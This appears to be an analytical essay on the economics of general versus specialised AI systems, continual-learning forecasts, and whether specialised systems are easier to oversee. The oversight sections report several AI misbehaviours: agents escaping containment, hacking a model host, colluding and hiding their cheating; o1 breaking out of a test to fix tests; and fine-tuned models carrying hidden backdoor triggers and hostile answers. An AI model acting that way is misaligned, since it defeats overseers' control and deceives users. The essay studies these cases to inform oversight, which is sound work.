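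That threshold rises as AI gets cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of capability falls fast. If g and s both fell by 90% and set-up costs stayed the same, the gap between g and s would shrink to a tenth of a cent, and a job would need 1.95 billion queries to justify its own system.

### Small models for repetitive work

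Set-up can cost much less than $2 million if the developer fine-tunes an existing small model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA, recommends this for agents. It counts a model as small if an ordinary consumer device can run it fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

An agent that processes expense claims, for example, might call a language model thousands of times a day to find the date on a receipt and return it in a fixed format. Developers write long prompts to keep a general model on this task. The NVIDIA researchers think a small model trained for the task would do it well enough and get the format wrong less often. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion, and that fine-tuning it takes only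 a few hours on a graphics chip.

Their method starts with an agent that already uses a general model. The developer records the agent's calls to the model, removes private information, and uses software to group the calls into recurring tasks. About 10,000 to 100,000 examples are normally enough to fine-tune a small model, which can also learn from the general model's answers through distillation. The developer repeats the process as the agent's work changes.

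The researchers estimated the share of calls that small models could take over in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates programs by looking at the screen. These are judgements about what each agent does, and the paper reports no test in which small models took over the calls.

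Even if the estimates are right, the savings are smaller than the difference in running costs suggests. If all calls cost the same on the large model, moving 40 to 70% of them to a model that costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much cuts the bill by 36 to 68%. The large model would keep the hardest calls, which are probably the longest, so the real saving would be lower. If small models handled 60% of calls at a tenth of the price, they would account for only 13% of spending.

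Small models may also spend much of their time idle. A server costs about the same per hour whether it is busy or not. The provider of a general model can fill its servers with all kinds of requests, but a server that only reads receipts may get few requests at night. If it is a tenth as busy as the general model's servers, a tenfold saving per query disappears. Someone also has to set it up and maintain it. The NVIDIA researchers accept this objection and say the economics depend heavily on the case, though they expect better scheduling software and cheaper infrastructure to help.

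NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion. The paper cites NVIDIA's own small models as evidence that such models are good enough, and NVIDIA's software as a way to keep servers busy. But the company also sells chips to the labs that run the largest models, and the researchers state that the views are their own. A 2025 survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, also recommends small models by default and large ones for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and very long documents.

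### Choosing a model for each query

A company that uses several models needs a router, software that picks a model for each query. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calculates that if a router could perfectly predict how well each model would do on each query, it could match the best single model at 85% lower cost.

Real routers save much less. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several routers with 13 leading models, of which GPT-5 was the most accurate overall. The best router matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, but several others never reached that accuracy. OpenRouter, a commercial service which chooses from a larger set of models, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5.

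The routers seemed to identify the subject of a question well enough, but they often failed to pick a model that would get a hard question right. In a separate test with 20 small models, at most three of the models correctly answered each of 410 questions, and two of the leading routers got less than a quarter of these right. A model's stated speciality can also be misleading. Fin-R1, which its developers had trained for financial reasoning, was one of the best small models at programming.

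This is a problem for Drexler's map of tasks, because the service nearest to a request may not be the one that succeeds. Li and colleagues also found that adding models soon brought little improvement, even with a perfect router, and that a small, well-chosen set could beat a larger one chosen at random.

The savings from routing also depend on the type of task. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reviews an earlier router that divided queries between GPT-4 and a weaker model. On a conversation test, the router cut costs by a factor of 3.66 while keeping about 95% of GPT-4's score. On mathematical word problems, it cut costs by a factor of only 1.49 and kept 87% of the score.

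### The market for practice tasks

The developers of general models also buy reinforcement-learning environments, each of which teaches a model one kind of work. One environment might be a copy of Excel in which the model has to build a pivot table, and another a copy of Airbnb in which it has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this trade and found that environments for mathematics and programming came first, and that demand is now growing for environments that teach office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

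| What labs buy | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| A copy of a website | $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One practice task | $200–2,000 |
| One decent programming task, by July 2026 | $5,000 or more |

A lab that wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies and that more than 35 companies sold environments. By July, the three largest suppliers each had annual revenue of over $1 billion, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026). Experts had worked 2.5 million hours in three months for one of them, Mercor. Meta had assigned about 3,000 of its own engineers full-time to making tasks and environments.

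Some programming tasks cost much less, because software can build them from public code. DeepSeek trained one model on 24,667 tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub. But Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that labs should pay for better ones. They expected a model to write about 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million tokens, and to make 64 attempts at each task in each of five training runs:

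- 0.5 × $15 × 64 × 5 = $2,400.

Paying only $100 for a task would make little sense if a bad task wastes $2,400 of computing. Erdil and colleagues sell environments, so they benefit if labs believe this. Computing for a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, according to a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, though a commenter thought this estimate was 10 to 100 times too low.

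Labs also have to keep buying new tasks. Training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2 or 3% of attempts at first, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. Labs reuse the environment itself for later models.

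Suppliers are buying recordings of people at work to make tasks more realistic. One supplier, micro1, plans to spend $1 billion on company data within a year, according to Constantin's *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (2026). In China, a full recording of a piece of work can sell for about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400), according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Labs there have started to check whether such data improves their models, and have blacklisted some suppliers for messy data.

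The simple cost model leaves these purchases out. Let e be the cost of practice material for each task the general system learns. The general system then saves

- f − a − e − (g − s)q

per task. With the earlier invented numbers and e at $1 million, it needs about 1,180 tasks to be cheaper, instead of 540. With e at $1.9 million it never is, because it saves only $50,000 on set-up and spends an extra $100,000 on queries.

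A specialised system needs practice too, so f includes many of the same costs. The general system's advantage comes from what the tasks have in common, such as language and basic reasoning, and from practice at one job that helps with another. How much practice carries over is unclear, and it affects how soon AI could do most jobs. One supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that practice on them doesn't carry over as well to other abilities. Labs also pay for practice in many kinds of office work, which they would have less reason to do if learning a few were enough.

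So far, though, shared costs are much larger than the cost of teaching individual skills. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. According to 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, the leading labs' data budgets for 2026 will exceed $10 billion, which is only slightly more than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. The labs are mostly adding the skills they buy to a few general models, so this spending supports the forecast that AI systems will have a wide range of skills but rely on built-in knowledge.

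### Practising once or reading every time

A general learner could avoid the cost of practice by reading the manual, but it would have to process the manual again for each query. Suppose the manual is 50,000 tokens long and the provider charges $1 per million input tokens, so reading it adds 5 cents to every query. Suppose teaching the job in advance takes 1,000 practice tasks, each costing $2,000 plus $2,400 of computing, for a total of $4.4 million. Reading is then cheaper for up to 88 million queries. The break-even point is higher if the provider saves the processed manual between queries and charges less for reusing it, or if the manual changes so often that the lab would have to repeat the practice.

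Reading saves money only if the model then does the job properly, and models have often misapplied what they read. But no lab would spend millions of dollars on practice tasks for a single company's rules for approving expenses, which might come up only a few thousand times a year, so a model that does that job will have to read the rules.

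## How does the answer change forecasts of when AI transforms the economy?

Labs can't profitably train models on every company's own rules. How long this delays the automation of most work depends on how developers respond. They could keep adding skills one at a time. They could build AI that is good at AI research and use it to find better methods sooner. Or they could release a general learner whose copies pool what they learn at work.

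### How fast each route could go

Teaching AI one skill at a time works well for tasks that many employers share, but badly for tasks specific to one company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that office jobs involve 20,000 shared skills and that labs can teach models 5,000 a year. The labs would finish in four years. If each of a million companies also has 20 procedures of its own, that adds 20 million skills, which would take another 4,000 years. Models would have to learn those procedures by reading or on the job.

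If AI speeds up research, later discoveries will come sooner. In his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel guessed that continual learning might need another 5 to 10 years to reach a human level. If AI doubled the pace of research, that would fall to 2.5 to 5 years, and at six times the pace it would be 10 to 20 months. These figures assume a constant speed-up, but a real one would vary. Better models could accelerate research further, or a shortage of chips for experiments could slow it down.

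Pooled learning contributes nothing until somebody builds a system that can learn this way, but it could then be very fast. A thousand copies do as much work in a day as one person does in four years. If a problem comes up once in a thousand working days, they will meet it about once a day. The next thousand copies will mostly meet the same problems, so Patel expects diminishing returns. What a copy learns about one client's filing system also won't help with the next client's.

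The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel that each copy might consist of a cognitive core plus the knowledge for its job. The developer would regularly distil what all the copies had learned into a central model. Each copy would be a specialist, but the system as a whole would be a general learner.

### Patel's argument from December 2025

Patel was puzzled that some people expected AGI soon and were also enthusiastic about the labs' spending on reinforcement-learning environments. By AGI he meant something like AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. His argument runs roughly as follows:

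1. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, or they won't.
2. If they will, training them in each skill beforehand is pointless.
3. If they won't, AGI isn't close, because no set of skills chosen in advance covers even one whole job.
4. So the spending on practice tasks is either a waste or a sign that AGI is some way off.

Patel supported the third step with a conversation he had heard at a dinner. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was really a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed why people are worth employing. A person learns such tasks from a few corrections, whereas it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task.

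Millidge thought the labs were repeating expert systems on a large scale, except that they pay specialists for worked examples instead of rules. He took this as slight evidence that AI will take longer to transform the economy, since a system that learned as people do wouldn't need so much expensive preparation.

The second step is too strong. Even if a learner were two years away, a lab could earn back the cost of teaching a model Excel long before then, and the learner would benefit from starting with the skill. Patel accepted that it makes sense to build in common tools such as web browsers, because the developer pays once and every copy benefits. He also thought that labs wouldn't teach models to make consultants' slides if they expected to automate AI research soon, but this is weak evidence of what labs expect because they have customers who want slides this year.

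The third step matters more for forecasts. It fails if AI can transform the economy without learning on the job, or if models that can't learn on the job can help build models that can.

### Mowshowitz's reply

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had already answered an earlier version of the argument. In that version, from mid-2025, Patel compared instructing a model to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student plays until the first mistake and then has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker.

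Mowshowitz thought this understated what a teacher of models can do. The notes can run to millions of tokens, the teacher can build tools for the student, and the same student can return in exactly the same state as often as needed. Patel had complained that Anthropic's programming agent undid an optimisation he had worked out with it, because the session summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested putting the reason in a code comment, as human programmers do.

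Mowshowitz also pointed out that employees are expensive to train, and that many don't earn back their cost for years. Few companies had put comparable effort into preparing a model for one job, partly because a better model would soon come out. A specialised model could also pass unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, as a junior employee does. He expected even the models of 2025 to have a transformational effect eventually, as people reorganised work around what they could do.

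This answer is good where someone can write the lesson down, but weaker for the dots on the slides, since models have been poor at working out rules from a set of cases. Mowshowitz and Patel also disagree partly because they were forecasting different things. Companies could reorganise much of their work around models that don't learn, and people would still have to do the local parts of most jobs. Mowshowitz would call that transformation, but it would fall well short of Patel's 95%.

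Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, questioned whether human learning is so different from how labs already train models. He thought people learn on the job mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which is also how reinforcement learning works. Models are worse at judging their own work reliably, and they learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt saw both as differences of degree, and saw progress on both.

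### Could practice itself produce a learner?

Training a model beforehand may teach it to learn on the job, though Patel treated the two as alternatives. GPT-3 picked up in-context learning from predicting text. Similarly, a model that has practised with thousands of different programs might learn how to explore a program it has never seen.

Frontier models gained little from repeated play of an unfamiliar board game in July 2026. Newer models clearly improved with practice that autumn, after labs had bought many more training environments. The added environments may not be the reason, because the newer models also differed in many other ways. A cleaner test would take two versions of one model, give one of them more varied practice, and measure how quickly each improved at a job new to both.

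If varied practice does teach AI systems how to learn, the spending that Patel called pointless would produce a system that can learn, and would be a reason to expect one sooner.

### Models that do the research

In December 2025, Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher would solve continual learning, but he changed his mind within a year. He had doubted it because people had worked on the problem for most of a century, and the researcher itself would lack the basic learning abilities of a child.

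One reason was evidence from inside the labs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three months at Anthropic. Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) reports that METR concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in research. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

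OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

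Mathematics influenced Patel even more. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in September 2026, as Patel notes, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

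A proof requires no knowledge of a particular workplace, so these results show how far built-in skill and persistent search can go without learning on the job. Patel argues that AI research suits this combination even better than mathematics does, because an AI lab mainly wants a recipe that trains better models and can test one by running it. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI proves theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful new questions. That limitation is serious in mathematics, where people mainly want understanding, but less so in AI research.

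One critic replied that somebody must first decide what to measure, and that this is most of the work. Patel (2026) answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters a video game it has never seen. The video-game measure tests learning, so automated researchers could work on continual learning directly.

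The critic still has a point. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Patel's answer was that researchers can mostly do without the skill of devising good measures. Models are improving at it, though. Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

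Patel gave up only the belief that models without basic learning abilities couldn't help to discover them. In late November he still said that models lack those abilities, are worse than people at almost everything, and couldn't edit his videos. The change removes the third step of his argument, because the fact that today's systems can't learn on the job no longer implies a long wait for one that can. He now expects AI research to make as much progress in one year as it made in the about six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. This is the sixfold speed-up applied above to his old guess of 5 to 10 years.

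### From 27 hours to a month

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. A working month is about 167 hours. If the trend continues, models reach it in

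- 3.6 × log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 9.5 months,

or around September 2027. The date depends on the starting point and the doubling time.

| Assumption | Months until a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 9.5 |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times as long | 5 |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 14 |
| 27 hours now, doubling every 196 days | 17 |
| 3 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 21 |

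The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, where ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how far horizons would move if METR's human times were consistently too long or too short by the typical difference between two people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. The 196-day figure is the long-run doubling time METR (2026) gave in January, for models going back to GPT-2.

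Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for the systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress on METR's chart was less impressive than it looked, although this matters less for a projection that starts at 27 hours.

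The row that starts from 3 hours is a rough estimate for real work. When OpenAI's staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents finish 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That implies a horizon of about 3 hours.

The difference is bigger when an employer wants more reliable work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real task that the companies' models complete 80% of the time. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports the results as about 16 minutes for OpenAI's models and 9 for Google's. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon had grown much more slowly since June than those estimates had, so 21 months may be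 optimistic. But staff may delegate some tasks that nobody could finish, which would make the models look worse than they are.

Even a precisely measured 167-hour horizon wouldn't show that a model can learn a job over several months. METR's tasks are separate projects, and the model starts each one without having worked for that employer. Suppose an outside accountant needs 40 hours to sort out a company's monthly accounts, while its own bookkeeper, who knows which suppliers send late invoices, needs 6. A model with a 40-hour horizon could do the work as the outsider would. The horizon doesn't measure whether the model would need less effort by the twelfth month, or notice that a supplier had changed its habits.

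A long project requires some learning, because an agent fills its context many times and has to keep track of what it has found. The ability to complete longer projects is therefore some evidence that agents can learn within a project, but weak evidence that they can learn from one project to the next.

### Who expects what, and when

Forecasters who expect AI research to accelerate sharply give much earlier dates for economic transformation than those who don't. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind. Erdil traced their disagreement to the likelihood of a software-only singularity, in which better AI uses a fixed supply of chips and data more efficiently to produce still better AI, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of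 this within three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

The view of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is closer to Kokotajlo's. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports what Christiano thinks could happen if nobody slows AI development.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Does it depend on continual learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | 1 in 3 chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow a government | Not at first: AI speeds up research without it |
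| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Over 50% chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 | Not at first: automated research supplies it |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Not at first: automated research supplies it |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years | Entirely |
| Patel, December 2025 | AGI within a decade or two | Almost entirely |
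| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation, with a median date of 2040 | Partly |

In a mid-2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn details and preferences on the job as well as a person does. Kokotajlo replied that he gave even odds for the end of 2028. He reasoned that once AI automates research, methods that would otherwise come in 2032 would come within the year. He imagined that before then, developers would fine-tune models again every week, and eventually every day, on data from real work. Such frequent updates would make models forget some of what they had learned earlier, unless research solved that problem too.

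Erdil's date depends less directly on continual learning. If a limited supply of data holds research back, copies that learn at work would help by bringing in data that nobody has now. So if a learner arrived early by some other route, Erdil's date could also be earlier.

Past forecasts give some reason to prefer the earlier dates. Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, did worst. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months took 6 to 18 months. Progress ran at 70 to 90% of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. In August 2025, Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

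Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that METR's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January guess, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the figure comes from different tasks.

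Todd's scores mostly concern benchmarks and revenue, and a model can do well on a fixed set of mathematics problems with built-in skill alone. The scores therefore favour the earlier dates in the table from people who expect progress on checkable research to be enough. They are little help in judging Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years, because none of the scored questions was about how well a system learns a job.

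Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on national income or employment by October 2026. Many people say this is because companies adopt new technology slowly. Patel rejected that explanation in December 2025. He argued that skilled immigrants start work in unfamiliar companies all the time, and that a model that could learn as they do would be even easier to take on. He estimated that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue in August 2026 was only about half a percent of $20 trillion.

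## Are specialised systems easier to oversee?

Overseeing an AI system means finding out what it will do, noticing when it goes wrong, and being able to stop or correct it. If AI research speeds up as much as Patel and Kokotajlo expect, people will have less time for this. Drexler thought that a collection of task-focused services would be much easier to oversee than a single general agent. He was partly right, but a narrow range of tasks matters less than whether a system stays the same after its developer has tested it and how much it does without asking anyone.

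### Drexler's safety case

Many writers on AI risk have worried that a very capable system would try to gain money and computing power, and to stop people from switching it off, because these help with almost any goal. Drexler answered that they don't help with a bounded task, such as translating one document with a limited amount of computing. Acquiring a data centre first would only make a translation service slower and more expensive. Training that rewards speed and economy therefore discourages such behaviour. Developers can also limit the information a service has, the size of its network and what it stores between jobs.

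Drexler's separation of learning from use also helps with safety. The developer can test each upgrade before release and use one copy's mistake to correct them all. Suppose 100,000 self-driving cars run the same software, and the developer corrects every car as soon as one of them makes a new kind of mistake. Only one car ever makes that mistake, so the average owner's risk of it is 1 in 100,000. A car that learned alone would have to make each mistake itself to learn from it. But identical cars also share any flaw the developer hasn't found, so a fault that appears only when the clocks go back would affect all 100,000 cars on the same night.

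Independent systems would then check one another's work. One system might propose a spacecraft design while several others competed to find flaws in it. Drexler thought developers could prevent collusion by giving the systems different knowledge and roles, and no memory of earlier dealings with each other.

People would still choose the goals. Drexler accepted that armies and companies would hand fast tactical decisions to AI, because the quicker side has an advantage. But he saw little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, such as whether to enter a war or a market. More is at stake in those decisions, and speed matters less, so people have time to judge the AI's advice.

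The argument about checking depends heavily on the checkers being independent. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of serious flaws get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, at least 5% get past all three, which is 50 times as many. Specialised systems fine-tuned from the same general model may well share blind spots. If thousands of products derive from five or six general models, a buyer has only five or six independent checkers to choose from.

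### Gwern on tools and agents

People may also lose the role that Drexler gave them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern distinguishes a tool, which supplies information and leaves the decision to a person, from an agent, which acts on its own answer. A map app that suggests a route is a tool, and a self-driving car is an agent. Gwern expects tools to lose out to agents, for two reasons.

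One is that people are slow. If a person's share of the time that a process takes is h, then speeding up everything else can never make the process faster by more than

- maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ h.

If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast AI would only double the firm's speed. As the AI improves, the firm gains more by removing the overseer.

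People also get worse at checking. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking the wrong square.

Gwern's other reason is that agents think better. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up should give better answers than one that can't. An agent can also act as a tool and only give advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This argument compares ideal systems, and Gwern notes that a real agent needs enough data to learn when not to act. GPT-3 gained broad abilities by predicting fixed text, without taking any actions, so agency isn't necessary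 for them. But developers soon trained its successors to use tools and run programs, much as Gwern predicted.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that labs build agents because their customers want them. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent, whether or not the developer wants that. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

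This is a strong objection to relying on human approval, but it concerns autonomy rather than range. A trading program does only one thing but can act thousands of times a second. Some chatbots can discuss any subject, yet they take no action beyond answering. A company could therefore use only specialised systems and have nobody watching them. An agent can still have Drexler's other safeguards, a bounded task and fixed weights. Gwern also accepts that law and fear of rare disasters may slow the change.

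Combining general and specialised systems doesn't remove the problem. An overseer could thoroughly test every specialised program that Claude used to design proteins and still learn nothing about how Claude chose which ones to run.

### When services interact

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to price a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.998 times its rival's, and the other at 1.27 times its rival's. Together, these rules raised both prices by about 27% per round. The biologist Michael Eisen, who noticed this and worked out the rules, saw the higher price reach more than $23 million. Both programs had very narrow tasks, and testing either one alone would have revealed no fault.

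Drexler warned about a more serious version of this, in which connected services start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that developers need to study when such behaviour appears. Testing every combination isn't practical, because 1,000 services form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and the developer may later upgrade any of the services.

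AI systems can also work together against the people in charge. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for an assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their instructions.

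Those agents could communicate and were working on an assignment together, which is close to the opposite of what Drexler recommended. So the incident doesn't show that separate critics with different training would collude, but it does show that a leading lab can fail to keep agents contained, even in an exercise about safety. A developer who relies on separation has to enforce it, although customers often want faster communication between services.

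### Testing a system that changes

A frozen model is easier to test because every copy has the same weights. If one hospital's copy refuses to exceed a dose limit, another hospital's copy will normally refuse in the same situation. The developer can run a million tests before release, and the results still apply a year later.

Tests don't cover everything, because a wrong document in the context can still mislead the model, and an agent that keeps notes may behave differently in its sixth month than on its first day. But people can read or delete the notes, or restore the model to the state it was in when it passed its tests.

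A system that changes its weights as it works is harder to test. Suppose it updates every night, and each update has a 0.1% chance of spoiling some behaviour that the developer tested. After n updates, the chance that at least one has done so is

- 1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which comes to 31% after a year. If 10,000 customers each have a copy that learns separately, there are 3.65 million different versions in that year. A developer who retrains one central model every month has 12.

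The owner could rerun automatic tests after each update and restore the previous night's weights if any fail. This would catch a model that had forgotten a dose limit, but not one with a new habit that nobody had thought to test for. The people who wrote the original tests couldn't have known what this copy would later learn. Drexler's preference for pooled learning and tested releases is most persuasive here. His argument would apply equally to one enormous general model, so it supports built-in knowledge but gives little reason to prefer specialised systems to general ones.

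### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

One of Drexler's suggestions was to control what information goes into a system. Removing a skill from a finished network is difficult, so the natural approach is to leave the relevant text out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could help someone cause harm.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One model's training data was unfiltered. For the others, software first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. The strictest version removed every document that contained two or more of the terms, which was 8 to 9% of the total. In a milder version, a small neural network checked some of these documents and restored the ones it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation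 as the training.

The researchers then asked the models about biology that isn't dangerous itself but that people working on dangerous biology would tend to know. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. But they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of other subjects and of common sense.

Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further, so the researchers also tried to put the knowledge back. After 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the filtered models still knew less than the unfiltered one. Most earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, fail within a few hundred steps. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of these safeguards, but didn't affect the filtered models.

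But the filtered models could use the missing information when it was in their context. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the right summary. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add later, scrambles the network's internal signals when a forbidden subject comes up, and it did interfere with this kind of reading. None of the defences stopped someone who could both retrain the model and supply the documents.

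These were small models, and the questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what anyone would need to cause harm. For facts, though, it is fairly clear that filtering controls what is built into a system but has little effect on what the system can learn later. Filtering would work well for a task-specific system that has no access to outside documents. With a general learner, overseers also have to control what it reads.

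That can be an advantage if the developer keeps the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users and disconnect it for everyone else. The company can't do this if the knowledge is in the model's weights, because the same weights serve every user, so it has to rely on the model to refuse.

### Narrow training with broad effects

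Many specialised systems start as general models, and fine-tuning a model for one job can change much more than how it does that job. Betley and colleagues showed this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing a security weakness that the assistant didn't mention to the user.

The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developers wouldn't want. In some, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

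A copy that the researchers fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, so training on code alone wasn't the cause. Another copy stayed normal after training on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure code to teach a security class. The harm seems to have come from the examples' implication that the assistant secretly works against the people it is helping. One plausible explanation is that the network already had a general pattern for that kind of character, and strengthening it was the easiest way to fit the new examples.

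The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. Its answers to other questions were misaligned only when the marker was present. A tester who didn't know about the marker would have found nothing wrong.

The damage varies between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal signals on a question before the fine-tuning could partly predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This held even for signals from the pretrained model, before its developer had turned it into an assistant. Developers may eventually be able to predict which questions to test. The researchers also tried to avoid the problem by changing the schedule of the narrow training, but found no strong examples of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better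 elsewhere.

A company that fine-tunes a model on good contracts faces less risk, since secure code had no such effect. But companies don't always know what is in their data. If a thousand old files show staff hiding fees from customers, a model trained on them to format invoices might also learn to be dishonest.

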